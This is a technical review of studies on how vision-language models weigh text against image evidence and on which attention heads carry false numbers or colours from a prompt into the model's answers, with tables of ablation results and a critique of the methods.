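A total of 0.05 gives the text answer a 51% probability, which is nearly a tie, and a total of 1.00 gives it 73%. In practice, the model leaned towards the image on documents and towards the text on real-world scenes. The text contributes almost the same amount in both columns, so the difference comes mainly from the image, which provides much weaker evidence on scenes. The model therefore favours the text on scenes even though it gives images more weight. If both weights were 1, the text answer's probability would be 82% for documents and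 95% for scenes.

### Differences between the models' weights

Barua and colleagues tested four open models and repeated the analysis on larger versions of three of them. In the next table, a weight ratio above 1 means the model gives text more weight than images. The evidence ratio compares the average strength of the text and image evidence before weighting. Both columns show the range over the three datasets. R² is the share of variation in the models' preferences that the rule predicts.

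| Model | Weight ratio, text to image | Evidence ratio, text to image | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.06–1.45 | 1.4–2.7 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.97–1.03 | 1.2–2.4 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.56–0.68 | 1.4–2.9 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.58–0.68 | 1.5–3.4 | 0.82 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.96–1.27 | 1.4–3.8 | 0.69 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.80–0.90 | 1.3–3.0 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.56–0.65 | 1.9–3.1 | 0.86 |

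The text provided stronger evidence than the image for every model on every dataset, probably because the passage states an answer, while the model has to work one out from the image. A model can therefore follow the text most of the time without giving it extra weight, which offers another explanation for what Deng and colleagues called "blind faith in text".

The weight a model gives to text and images doesn't depend only on its developer. Both Qwen3.5 models weight them more like GLM-4.6V-Flash, from another company, than like Qwen2.5-VL. Size can matter too, since Qwen2.5-VL gives text more weight at 3 billion parameters but weights the two about equally at 7 billion.

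Two other rules fit the four main models less well. Assuming that a model uses only the source it is more certain about lowered R² by 0.22 to 0.35, and setting both weights to 1 lowered it by 0.14 to 0.32. Letting the effect of the text depend on the strength of the image evidence raised R² by at most 0.001 in these models.

The weights also predicted responses to new kinds of damage. Barua and colleagues blacked out parts of the image and rewrote the passage in progressively vaguer terms. In one example, where the image shows Fischer skis and the passage says they are Rossignol, the vaguest version no longer mentions a brand. Weights from the blur and random-word experiments predicted preferences almost as well as weights fitted to the new data, with R² differing by no more than 0.021 in the four main models.

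But the researchers always put the image before the text and fitted separate weights for each dataset, so their evidence of stability covers only that order and only comparisons within a dataset. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports that a model's preference for text or images can reverse with the dataset, the order of the inputs and the mix of evidence. None of the factors in that study reliably predicted which source a model would favour. Both results can hold if a model's fitted weights are stable under blurring but change when the text comes first.

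Barua and colleagues also compared the probabilities of two fixed answers rather than scoring free descriptions. When the models reasoned and then chose between the same answers in a multiple-choice format, their choices matched the measured preference in 75 to 82% of cases. The rule is also limited for prompt-induced hallucination because the conflicting text it covers is a separate passage, whereas "Describe the four waterlilies" is both a claim about the image and an instruction.

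### When the image conflicts with a stored prior

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, applied a similar idea to images that conflict with stored priors. One of their images shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where a model would expect a parrot. The model completes a statement about the image, and the researchers record whether it gives the image's answer or the expected one. They model the probability P of the image's answer as

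log [P / (1 − P)] = a · log τ − b · π + c

Here τ measures the clarity of the image, and π measures the strength of the prior, which is how strongly the model favors "parrot" when given no image. The constant c sets the starting level. For blur of radius σ, τ = 1/(1 + σ²), so τ = 1 for an unblurred image.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a is 0.31 and b is 0.22. When the image is clear, the model gives the image's answer in 73.4% of cases. Blur of radius 8 lowers the left side of the equation by about 1.29, which would reduce that share to about 43%. Increasing the strength of the prior by one unit would instead reduce it to about 69%.

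The estimates of a and b were positive in all eleven open models, spanning eight architectures. So clearer images made the image's answer more likely, and stronger priors made it less likely. Every estimate was clearly different from zero except the effect of the prior in Gemma-3-12B. The estimates varied about as much between samples of images as between models, so they are not a reliable way to rank the models.

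The effects of image clarity and prior strength were largely independent. In seven models, heavy blur reduced the share of answers that followed the image by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the prior was weak, moderate or strong. The researchers applied this blur at the model's input size. When they blurred a larger original instead, shrinking it for the model removed most of the blur, and in three models the measured effect of clarity almost disappeared.

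Whether a model follows the image depends more on the object that conflicts with the prior than on the rest of the picture. In nine models, restoring only that object in a heavily blurred image raised the share of answers that followed the image by 10 to 35 percentage points, while restoring an equal area elsewhere made little difference. But sharpening the object in a clear image did not help.

Vankadaru and DuTell also changed the strength of the prior by adding a text prefix to the statement. In three LLaVA models, a prefix that strengthened the prior made the expected answer more likely, and a prefix that weakened it made the answer shown in the image more likely. Because the image stayed the same, this is better evidence of a causal effect than a comparison between different images.

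Text overrode the models' prior more often than images did. When the researchers replaced the image with a sentence stating the answer it showed, the same three models gave that answer in 95 to 98% of cases, compared with 74 to 76% with the image. This agrees with Barua and colleagues' finding that text tends to provide stronger evidence.

### Tests on commercial models

Vankadaru and DuTell ran the behavioural part of their study on three commercial models in November 2026, but they could not trace the internal route from image to answer as they did in the open models. The table shows how often each model gave the answer that matched the image, counting only images for which it gave the expected answer when given the text alone.

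| Model | Clear image (%) | Heavy blur (%) | Effect of clarity, a | Effect of prior, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.1 | 76.1 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.0 | 84.2 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.1 | 90.8 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

These three models followed a clear image more often than any of the eleven open models, whose rates ranged from 64% to 82%. Blur still made them less likely to follow the image, and the effect of clarity was clearly above zero in each.

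The evidence for an effect of the prior is weaker. The effect was clearly above zero only in GPT-6.1 Sol, and even that result depended on how the researchers treated answers that matched neither option. They also had to estimate the prior's strength from the open models, because the commercial services did not provide usable probabilities for it. Gemini did return some token probabilities, but when the researchers used those instead, the estimated effect was slightly negative and not clearly different from zero.

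The high rates in this test don't measure how often the commercial models would accept a false premise, because the prompt didn't include the claim that the bird was a parrot.

### How much can these rules predict?

In the open models, clarity and the strength of the prior together explained only 3 to 10% of the deviance on new cases, where deviance is a measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the actual outcomes. Given one case where the model followed the image and one where it followed the prior, the formula ranked them correctly 60 to 71% of the time, against 50% by chance. The formula describes general tendencies but is a poor guide to what a model will do with a particular image.

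Barua and colleagues' R² values of 0.69 to 0.87 are much higher because their prediction task was easier. They predicted a continuous preference, while Vankadaru and DuTell predicted a choice between two answers. Barua and colleagues also measured each model's response to every image and passage separately before combining them. Vankadaru and DuTell assigned the same clarity to all images with the same amount of blur, although that blur may hide an eagle in one picture and leave it recognisable in another. They could not measure the image's effect separately, because the model's response to the image and statement together was the outcome they were trying to predict.

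## Which attention heads carry the false prompt into the answer?

In the three models that Rudman and colleagues studied, removing between three and ten attention heads stops most answers from repeating a false count (*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*). Many of these heads are in the first layer. The researchers tested only attention heads because earlier work had linked heads to copying and multilayer perceptrons to stored knowledge.

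The search therefore can't show whether perceptrons also help carry the false number. When Wang, Variengien and colleagues removed any single perceptron after the first layer of GPT-2 small, the model still did well at completing the sentence about Mary and John. When they removed all of those perceptrons together, it could no longer do the task.

### Testing one head at a time

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model has 28 layers of 28 attention heads (Yang, Yang et al., 2024, *Qwen2 Technical Report*). LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL both use it as their backbone, so each has 784 heads to test. Janus-Pro has 30 layers of 32 heads, or 960 in total (*Janus-Pro*, 2025).

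Rudman and colleagues removed each head separately by mean ablation. If H_t is the head's output at token position t, and the input has T positions, they computed the average

μ = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T) / T

and then put μ in place of the head's output at every position.

Suppose a head's output is a single number, and for the four words "Describe the four waterlilies" it is 1, 1, 9 and 1. The average is 3, so the ablation changes the output to 3 for every word. The output that later layers receive from this head then no longer distinguishes "four" from the other words. A real output is a vector, and the ablation averages each of its entries in the same way.

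Averaging still leaves a trace of the number. If the word "three" produced an output of 5 and "four" produced 9, the averages would be 2 and 3. An image in the input makes the trace much weaker. If the image adds 396 positions, each with an output of 1, the averages become 1.01 and 1.02.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues instead took the mean over many other sentences with unrelated names, so their replacement value didn't depend on the names in the sentence they were testing. Rudman and colleagues' version needs no second set of inputs, but its replacement value still depends slightly on the prompt. They say it preserves the head's overall level of activity, but this is only partly true, because outputs of 5 and −5 average to zero.

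After removing a head, the researchers gave the model the false prompts again. They scored the head by the share of answers that switched from the prompt's number to the true one. Switches to any other number did not count toward the score. The share must be calculated only over answers that originally repeated the prompt's number, because the best head in LLaVA-OneVision scores 49.0%, but that model repeated the prompt's number in only 42.6% of all its answers.

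### The highest-scoring heads

The table lists the ten highest-scoring heads in each model, with the percentage of answers that each one corrected when removed alone.

| Rank | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L0H3 (49.0) | L0H3 (38.9) | L0H20 (31.2) |
| 2 | L0H6 (37.9) | L0H6 (26.9) | L1H7 (28.0) |
| 3 | L0H26 (30.2) | L11H15 (16.7) | L14H27 (17.7) |
| 4 | L11H15 (27.9) | L0H11 (8.1) | L12H9 (17.5) |
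| 5 | L0H23 (27.5) | L15H8 (7.6) | L11H18 (15.6) |
| 6 | L0H24 (21.5) | L14H13 (7.1) | L13H2 (14.0) |
| 7 | L0H15 (20.8) | L0H10 (6.8) | L0H24 (13.4) |
| 8 | L14H9 (17.8) | L7H3 (6.5) | L14H28 (13.2) |
| 9 | L0H11 (16.8) | L0H24 (6.0) | L8H11 (12.9) |
| 10 | L17H22 (15.1) | L8H13 (5.5) | L8H3 (12.6) |

L0H3 and L0H6 rank first and second in both models built on Qwen2, which is relevant to whether the mechanism comes from the backbone. The scores fall faster in Qwen2-VL, where three heads stand out and the fourth corrects only 8% of answers. In LLaVA-OneVision, even the tenth head corrects 15%.

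The order of the lower-ranked heads is uncertain. The published scores are all consistent with whole numbers of answers out of totals of 298 for LLaVA-OneVision, 383 for Qwen2-VL and 372 for Janus-Pro. If those were the sample sizes, only eight answers separate Qwen2-VL's fifth head from its tenth, and a different set of pictures could easily change their order.

LLaVA-OneVision's ten scores add up to 264%, so removing different heads must often correct the same answer. This would happen if the heads were successive steps in one process, or if many answers were so borderline that any of several disturbances could change them. It would not happen if each head could supply the prompt's number on its own, because the other heads would still supply it after one was removed.

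### Why so many are in the first layer

Seven of LLaVA-OneVision's ten heads and five of Qwen2-VL's are in layer 0. An even spread of ten heads over 28 layers would put fewer than one in that layer. Janus-Pro has three heads in its first two layers and the other seven between layers 8 and 14. None of the lists includes a head from the last third of a model's layers.

Rudman and colleagues take this to mean that the prompt's number enters the model's processing early, before it has done much to combine text and image, and that later layers pass the number on. A head in layer 0 reads the token vectors before any other layer has changed them. It can't react to a conflict that later layers detect, so it probably processes the word "four" the same way when the picture really shows four waterlilies.

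But removing an early head could have a large effect even if the head doesn't carry the number. Every later layer uses the first layer's output, so the effect could also come from a head that prepares text in some more general way. The researchers plotted where the leading head in each model attends and found no clear peak at the number in the answer. They call these patterns inconclusive about how the model produces the number.

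### Removing several heads together

The researchers next removed the top 1, 3, 5 or 10 heads at once. The table shows the percentage of answers that switched to the true count.

| Model | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 49.0 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 38.9 | 67.1 | 66.9 | 3.4 |
| Janus-Pro | 31.2 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 77.9 |

In LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro, success rose with each larger group of heads removed, so Rudman and colleagues chose ten heads. In Qwen2-VL, removing five heads instead of three made almost no difference, and removing ten reduced success to 3.4%, so they chose three. They call the chosen heads PIH heads, short for prompt-induced hallucination.

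An answer with another wrong number, or with no number, also counts as a failure, so the 3.4% doesn't mean that Qwen2-VL went back to repeating the prompt's number. The researchers attribute the low score to removing more heads, which they say begins to interfere with the model's ability to generate text. The damage appears only when the last five heads on the list are removed together with the first five. Removing any one of those last five alone corrected between 5% and 7% of answers, so the scores for single heads didn't predict the collapse.

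Rudman and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-VL relies on a few specialised heads, while the other two models spread the work across more heads. The steep drop in Qwen2-VL's single-head scores fits this. The collapse is weaker evidence, because damage to text generation would hide any further correction the extra heads might have produced.

### How much copying did the removal stop?

The next table shows the results for all answers to false prompts, averaged over prompts that overstate the number of objects by one to five. For comparison, the researchers removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The last column is 100% minus the sum of the other two percentages.

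| Model | Heads removed | Prompt's number (%) | True number (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | none | 42.6 | 45.7 | 11.7 |
| | 10 random | 37.8 | 48.5 | 13.7 |
| | 10 PIH | 1.4 | 77.8 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | none | 56.5 | 37.7 | 5.8 |
| | 3 random | 54.6 | 39.0 | 6.4 |
| | 3 PIH | 3.2 | 70.7 | 26.1 |
| Janus-Pro | none | 64.1 | 30.5 | 5.4 |
| | 10 random | 58.3 | 34.0 | 7.7 |
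| | 10 PIH | 10.2 | 70.9 | 18.9 |

Removing the PIH heads nearly eliminated the copying of false counts in the two Qwen2-based models and reduced it by more than 80% in Janus-Pro. In the examples that Rudman and colleagues show, the models also stopped describing invented objects. Qwen2-VL had described a third pair of leggings, but after the heads were removed it described only the two pairs in the image.

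When the models stopped copying the prompt's number, they did not always give the correct one. In Qwen2-VL, the share of answers with the prompt's number fell by 53 points, but the share with the true number rose by only 33. The other 20 points went to answers that gave neither. Some of these contained no number, but many contained a different wrong one. Among answers with a number, 16% were still wrong in LLaVA-OneVision, 21% in Qwen2-VL and 26% in Janus-Pro, well above the shares that still repeated the prompt's number. Yet the models had counted the objects in these pictures correctly when asked directly.

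The models could still count without the heads. On questions that asked how many objects a picture showed and contained no false number, accuracy went from 78.5% to 79.3% for Qwen2-VL, from 80.3% to 79.4% for Janus-Pro, and from 76.9% to 81.2% for LLaVA-OneVision.

### Is the comparison with random heads strong enough?

The random heads came from the same layers as the PIH heads, so the comparison rules out that removing any seven heads from LLaVA-OneVision's first layer, along with three later heads, would have the same effect. But Rudman and colleagues don't say how many random groups they drew for each model, and a single group could be unusual.

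In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-8B and selected groups of 100 heads that attend to the relevant part of an image. They compared each group with random heads from the same layers in two experiments. In one, they forced the heads to attend to a particular part of the image and measured how much this changed the probability of the right answer. Scores for single random groups ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, and none of the selected groups did clearly better than its random counterparts.

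The other experiment blocked the heads from attending to the image. For the random groups, the average change in the probability of the right answer was within 0.004 of zero. Blocking the two most important selected groups lowered that probability by 0.116 and 0.126, a larger drop than for any of their 250 random groups.

Kadir and Sonntag rank a selected group among its random ones with the formula

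p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

where R is the number of random groups and b is the number that score at least as high as the selected group. With 20 random groups, p can be as low as 0.048. With one, it can't fall below 0.5, however large the difference.

By this standard, one random group would not be enough to show that the PIH heads are special. But mean ablation, like blocking, removes information from a head without forcing it to attend to something new, so there is less reason to expect random groups to vary widely. Removing the PIH heads also reduced prompt-following far more, by 41 to 54 points across the three models, compared with 2 to 6 points for random heads.

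### Do the same heads carry false colours?

Rudman and colleagues used CountBench both to choose the heads and to measure the effect of removing them, and they don't mention holding out any images for the final test. The counting results may therefore be somewhat too favourable. The heads might also handle only numbers, in which case removing them would not reduce hallucinations from other false premises.

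To test this, the researchers removed the same heads and gave the models prompts with a false colour, such as a request to describe a purple banana when the banana is yellow. The pictures came from another dataset, Visual CounterFact. The false colour was one, two or three steps from the true one on a colour wheel, so the prompt called a red object orange, yellow or green.

| Model | Repeated the false colour, before (%) | After removing the PIH heads (%) |
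|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | 79.7 | 20.3 |
| Janus-Pro | 85.2 | 44.6 |

The colour prompts were not used to choose the heads or how many to remove, so the colour results can't come from fitting that choice to particular pictures of countable objects. They also show that the heads' influence isn't limited to numbers. In LLaVA-OneVision, the effect is about as complete for colours as for counts.

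In Janus-Pro, removing the heads stopped 84% of the copying of false counts but only 48% of the copying of false colours. Some other part of the model must be able to carry a false colour into the answer much of the time. It could be other heads that matter less for counts, which a search that scores heads by corrected counts would tend to miss.

The two tasks are also quite similar, since "Describe the four waterlilies" and "Describe the purple banana" both put the false word directly before the noun. The colour test therefore doesn't show whether the same heads would matter for a question that only implies the falsehood, such as the one about the logo on a missing baseball cap.

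### A search based on missing objects

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, searched for heads using questions that assume the image contains an object that isn't there. They tested five other open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using one set of examples to find the heads and another to measure the effect of removing them.

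They scored heads by activation patching. For each image, they ran the model once with a neutral question and once with the false premise, and then copied one head's output from the neutral run into the other. They measured how strongly the model favoured the false answer by

L = log p(false answer) − log p(true answer)

A head's score is the drop in L after the copying, averaged over 256 examples. For example, if L falls from 1.2 to 0.9, the head scores 0.3 on that example, which means its original output was pushing the model towards the false answer. The researchers call heads with positive scores hallucination-driving and heads with negative scores, which push the other way, hallucination-resisting.

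They then removed between 30 and 64 driving heads from each model by setting their outputs to zero.

| Model | Hallucination rate before (%) | After removing driving heads (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4 | 22.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0 | 42.9 |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4 | 66.1 |

Removing the same number of random heads left the rates, averaged over five draws, near their original level. But the random heads came from anywhere in the model, so unlike Rudman and colleagues' comparison, this one doesn't control for depth. Removing the heads Jiang and colleagues had already chosen also reduced hallucinations about false attributes by 7 to 32 points and about false relations between objects by 3 to 20 points. As with the colour result, heads chosen on one type of false premise also affected others.

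The effects are smaller than in the counting study, even though Jiang and colleagues removed more heads. The driving heads are also mostly in the middle and deep layers, not the first. The two studies used different models, premises, scores and ways of removing heads, so the contrast has no single obvious cause. The removal method can matter a good deal. Jiang and colleagues used zero ablation because replacing outputs with a mean made their models' text unstable.

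When they removed the resisting heads, hallucinations increased in all five models. The counting study could not detect such heads because Rudman and colleagues scored heads only by how often removing them corrected an answer. A head that helps a model resist a false count would score close to zero.

### Does removing the heads cause other damage?

Removing heads that carry words from the prompt could easily harm a model, because most tasks require it to use the prompt. Rudman and colleagues ran three tests for such damage.

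The first was a copying task with pictures from CalTech101, a collection of labelled images. The prompt asked the model to repeat a sentence, such as "There is a chair in the image", if the picture contained the object. The sentence matched the picture, so copying it was correct.

The second was MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions that combine abilities such as recognising objects, reading text and reasoning about space. GPT-4 grades the answers because, according to *MM-Vet* (2023), it was the only grader that matched human marks well.

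The third was POPE, which asks whether a named object is in the picture, as in "Is there a chair in the image?" *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced it. Each of its three versions has 3,000 questions, and the correct answer to half of them is yes, according to *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026). The other half ask about absent objects, which each version chooses differently. One picks them at random, one picks objects that are common in the dataset, and one picks objects that often occur with something in the picture, such as skis for a scene with a snowboard.

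The table gives the accuracy or score before and after the removal.

| Test | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence copying | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 96.0 | 99.0 → 99.0 |
| MM-Vet | 50.5 → 50.7 | 43.9 → 42.8 | 46.5 → 44.8 |
| POPE | 89.3 → 89.3 | 85.0 → 86.0 | 86.3 → 87.3 |

These results rule out widespread damage, because a model that had lost much of its ability to recognise objects or write sensible answers would have done far worse on MM-Vet and POPE. The copying task also shows that the models don't need the PIH heads to reproduce a sentence from the prompt.

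Removing the heads may still cause smaller losses. The largest change in the table is Qwen2-VL's four-point drop on sentence copying, the task closest to what the heads seem to do, after only three heads were removed. On MM-Vet, Qwen2-VL lost 1.1 points and Janus-Pro lost 1.7. GPT-4 sometimes gives the same answer different marks, but *MM-Vet v2* (2024), which graded answers five times on a newer version of the test, reports a spread of only about 0.2 points in the total scores of models such as GPT-4o. Inconsistent grading alone is therefore unlikely to explain these drops, although they could come from the particular questions in the test.

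POPE is less informative than it looks because, like HalluScope's direct questions, it asks about an object without claiming that the object is there. A model can therefore answer well without giving any weight to a statement by the user.

None of the three tests covers cases where the prompt is right and the model would otherwise be wrong. LLaVA-OneVision miscounts about half of the pictures with seven objects, so a user who correctly mentions "the seven bottles" gives it useful information. If the PIH heads carry a true number the same way they carry a false one, the model would lose some of that help when they are removed. Similarly, when Deng and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B to resist false descriptions, it became less accurate with true ones.

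## How do these heads work differently in three models?

Removing the PIH heads makes all three models repeat false numbers and colours less often, but it changes the form of their answers differently. Janus-Pro mostly stops reusing the prompt's form. Qwen2-VL uses that form more often when it describes colours. LLaVA-OneVision does less of nearly every kind of copying, and its attention to the image rises the most. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman and colleagues conclude that the heads support copying in a different way in each model, though some of their measurements support this better than others.

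### Four forms of answer

The researchers sort answers by whether the content and the form each come from the prompt. For example, a prompt might ask for a description of "the 3 cats" when the picture shows two, or of "the purple banana" when the banana in the picture is yellow.

| Form | Counting | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | 3 cats | The purple banana |
| Soft copying | three cats | The banana is purple. |
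| Format copying | 2 cats | The yellow banana |
| No copying | two cats | The banana is yellow. |

The counting prompts always gave the number as a digit. A model can answer "3 cats" by copying that digit, but to answer "three cats" it has to use the digit's meaning. A digit in the answer is therefore a clue that the model copied the number, while a word suggests that it used the meaning, and checking this takes only one token.

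Text models have partly separate heads for these two kinds of copying. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for these heads in four text models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a sequence of tokens twice and used activation patching to find heads that raise the probability of the next token. To find heads that copy meaning, they ended the sequence with a word or name of several tokens, such as "waxwing", and looked for heads that raise the probability of the token after next, because such a head is probably carrying the whole word.

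With 32 of its token-copying heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy. Llama-3-8B, after the same treatment, rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent single line. Removing the meaning-copying heads instead made the models worse at translating words and giving synonyms, but they could still copy word for word.

The parallel with the PIH heads is loose. Feucht and colleagues found a weaker separation for single-token words, which include "3" and "three". Token-copying heads also need an earlier layer to record, at each position, which token came before. Layer 0 has no earlier layer, so the many PIH heads there can't be token-copying heads of this kind, though they could still prepare information that such heads use later.

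### Digits and words in the counting answers

For false prompts that contained a number, the next table shows the percentage of each kind of answer before and after the researchers removed the PIH heads.

| Model | Wrong, digit | Wrong, word | Correct, digit | Correct, word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 43.45 → 2.67 | 25.40 → 23.30 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 30.65 → 73.89 |
| Qwen2-VL | 28.44 → 4.53 | 33.11 → 16.94 | 0.05 → 0.00 | 38.40 → 78.53 |
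| LLaVA-OneVision | 7.57 → 0.25 | 45.62 → 15.29 | 0.30 → 0.25 | 46.51 → 84.21 |

The text of the paper gives 0.05% for Janus-Pro's correct digit answers before the removal, but the table's totals only add up with 0.50%.

Before the removal, at least 96% of the answers written as digits were wrong in each model, while slightly more than half of the answers written as words were right. When a model corrected the prompt's number, it nearly always wrote the correct number as a word.

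This makes it harder to tell why digits nearly disappeared. If corrected answers use words anyway, digits will become rarer whenever a model makes more corrections, even if its tendency to reuse the prompt's form hasn't changed. Rudman and colleagues reject this explanation because correct digit answers also became rarer, but those answers never made up more than 0.5% of the total. CountBench has only 491 pictures, each with five false prompts, so Qwen2-VL's fall from 0.05% to zero amounts to one answer.

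### Who keeps the prompt's form for colours?

The colour task has more room for change because models often kept the prompt's form in their answers. The share of all answers that kept this form, whether the colour was right or wrong, is the sum of the exact copying and format copying rates.

| Model | Kept the prompt's form, before (%) | After removing the PIH heads (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 92.4 | 65.3 |
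| Qwen2-VL | 40.2 | 54.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 93.6 | 36.7 |

The paper sometimes uses "format copying" for this combined share, although it defines the term more narrowly as giving the right content in the prompt's form. The two meanings give opposite results for two of the models. In LLaVA-OneVision, 99.0% of answers repeated the false colour before the removal, so at most 1% could be format copying in the narrow sense. Afterwards, 36.7% kept the prompt's form and 4.8% repeated the false colour, so at least 31.9% must have given the right colour in the prompt's form. By the same calculation, narrow format copying rose from at most 14.8% to at least 20.7% in Janus-Pro, and from at most 20.3% to at least 33.7% in Qwen2-VL.

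All three models gave the right colour more often, so "The yellow banana" became more common in each. The combined share rose only in Qwen2-VL.

### Janus-Pro

Removing the heads in Janus-Pro cut wrong digit answers from 43% to under 3% but hardly changed wrong word answers. Rudman and colleagues conclude that the removal mainly stops the model from reusing the prompt's form.

However, only some of the wrong answers written as words repeat the prompt's number, while others give a different wrong number. Before the removal, 64.1% of all answers repeated the prompt's number. At most 43.5% did so as a digit, so at least 20.6% were soft copies, which repeat the number as a word. After the removal, only 10.2% repeated the prompt's number in any form. Soft copying therefore fell by about half or more, and other wrong numbers took its place.

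The form of the answers still changed more than their content. Among answers that repeated the prompt's number, over 60% used a digit before the removal, and at most about a quarter did afterwards. This supports the researchers' conclusion better than the overall fall in digits does, because it excludes the corrected answers.

They also tested truthful prompts, such as "Describe the 3 cats" for a picture of three cats, and recorded the probability of the true count as a digit and as a word. In Janus-Pro, removing the heads made the digit less likely and the word more likely. When discussing limitations, they describe the change in Janus-Pro as less format copying and more soft copying. That can't refer to the answers to false counts, where soft copying fell. With a truthful prompt, "three cats" could come from the prompt or the picture, so a higher probability for the word doesn't necessarily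 mean more copying.

In the colour results, both Janus-Pro and LLaVA-OneVision move away from the prompt's form. The combined share fell by 27 points for Janus-Pro and by 57 for LLaVA-OneVision. Janus-Pro differs more in how often it repeats the false colour, which it still did in 44.6% of answers.

### Qwen2-VL

Rudman and colleagues describe Qwen2-VL as the opposite case, in which removing the heads increases format copying when the model corrects a false prompt. Part of their evidence is the rise from 40.2% to 54.0% in the colour task.

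Most of that rise comes from the larger number of corrected answers. Among answers with the right colour, about 56% used the prompt's form before the removal and 57% after it. Among answers that repeated the false colour, only about 36% used that form before the removal. If both percentages had stayed the same, the shift from wrong to right colours would still have raised the combined figure to about 52%. A change in how the model words its answers could therefore explain only about two of the 14 points.

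The other evidence comes from truthful prompts, where removing the heads lowered the probability of the true count as a word by 32.6% and raised its probability as a digit by 13.6%. The researchers use the percent sign for percentage points elsewhere, so these are probably points as well. If so, about 19 points of probability went to other tokens.

Under false prompts, by contrast, the share of Qwen2-VL's numerical answers containing digits fell from 28.5% before the removal to 4.5% afterwards, and none of the corrected answers contained a digit. The counting answers therefore don't support the claim that corrections follow the prompt's digit form more often.

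The two results can both be true, because the probabilities are for the true number when the prompt is correct, while the answer counts cover whatever number the model writes when the prompt is false. Most of the digits that disappeared were copies of a false number. Removing the heads could weaken the copying of a particular false digit while making the model more likely to write digits in general.

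A probability can also rise a long way without changing the answer. If Qwen2-VL gave the word a probability of 80% and the digit 5%, changes of the size reported would bring them to about 47% and 19%, and a model that always picks the most likely token would still write the word. Huang describes the same problem in GPT-2 small, which got 99.5% of a copying task right. Removing one of its five most important heads cut the probability of the right word by about a third on average, but that doesn't necessarily change which word is most likely. Huang therefore ranked heads by probability instead of accuracy.

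This removes the contradiction but doesn't explain why the digit became more likely. If the three heads carry the digit "3" from the prompt into the answer, removing them should make "3" less likely when the prompt is truthful too, as it did in Janus-Pro. Perhaps the heads do something less direct in Qwen2-VL, such as supplying the meaning of the number, and the model defaults to the digit without them. A more direct test would measure the probabilities of the false number, as a digit and as a word, under the same false prompts. The study compares probabilities before and after the removal only for the true count.

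The profile of Qwen2-VL is therefore the least certain of the three. Still, both kinds of false copying nearly vanished from its answers. Soft copying of counts fell from at least 28% of answers to at most 3.2%, and exact copying was also at most 3.2% afterwards.

### LLaVA-OneVision

Digits were already rare in LLaVA-OneVision's numerical answers, and fell from 7.9% to 0.5% of them, so the counting task provides little evidence about whether the heads affect the model's use of the prompt's form. Its false answers were mostly soft copies, which fell from at least 35% of all answers to at most 1.4%.

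In the colour task, removing the heads made LLaVA-OneVision lose both the false content and the prompt's form. It tended to write "The banana is yellow" where it had previously written "The purple banana". This is the best support for the researchers' statement that the model suppresses all forms of copying, although the statement isn't true of format copying in the narrow sense. The model could still copy when asked to, and repeated every sentence correctly.

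Rudman and colleagues also cite the truthful prompts, where the probability of the true count written as a word fell by 18%. They read this as less soft copying. But the picture supports the same word, so the fall could also mean that the model became less likely to state the true count at that point in its answer. The model did better on direct counting questions without the heads, which is evidence against a general loss of that kind but doesn't rule out an effect limited to "Describe" prompts.

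The results here show a mismatch similar to the one in Qwen2-VL. Removing the heads made the true count, written as a word, less likely when the prompt was truthful, but raised the share of correct word answers to false prompts from 46.5% to 84.2%. Removal can make the true number more likely than the prompt's number under a false prompt, even if it lowers the true number's probability under a truthful one.

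### Changes in attention to the image

Rudman and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-OneVision's gains come partly from greater use of the image. To test this, they measured each layer's image attention mass, the share of the answer tokens' attention that goes to image tokens rather than text. The table shows the layer with the largest change in each model.

| Model | Increase in image attention mass | Layer given in the text | Layer given in the figure caption |
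|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.121 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.053 | 22 | 27 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.037 | 27 | 22 |

For example, an increase of 0.121 would raise a layer's share from 30% to 42.1%. The text and the caption give different layer numbers for the other two models, apparently because one of the two passages swaps them. Both models have enough layers for either version to be right, and in either version the largest change comes late in each model. The researchers' results for all layers also show small changes spread over the later layers.

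The researchers didn't remove any heads from these layers. LLaVA-OneVision's PIH heads are in layers 0, 11, 14 and 17, so the change in layer 2 comes from other heads, whose input changed when seven heads in layer 0 were removed. The researchers call such effects secondary and did not trace them. They also don't report how much image attention changes when random heads are removed, so removing any heads at those depths might cause some of the increase.

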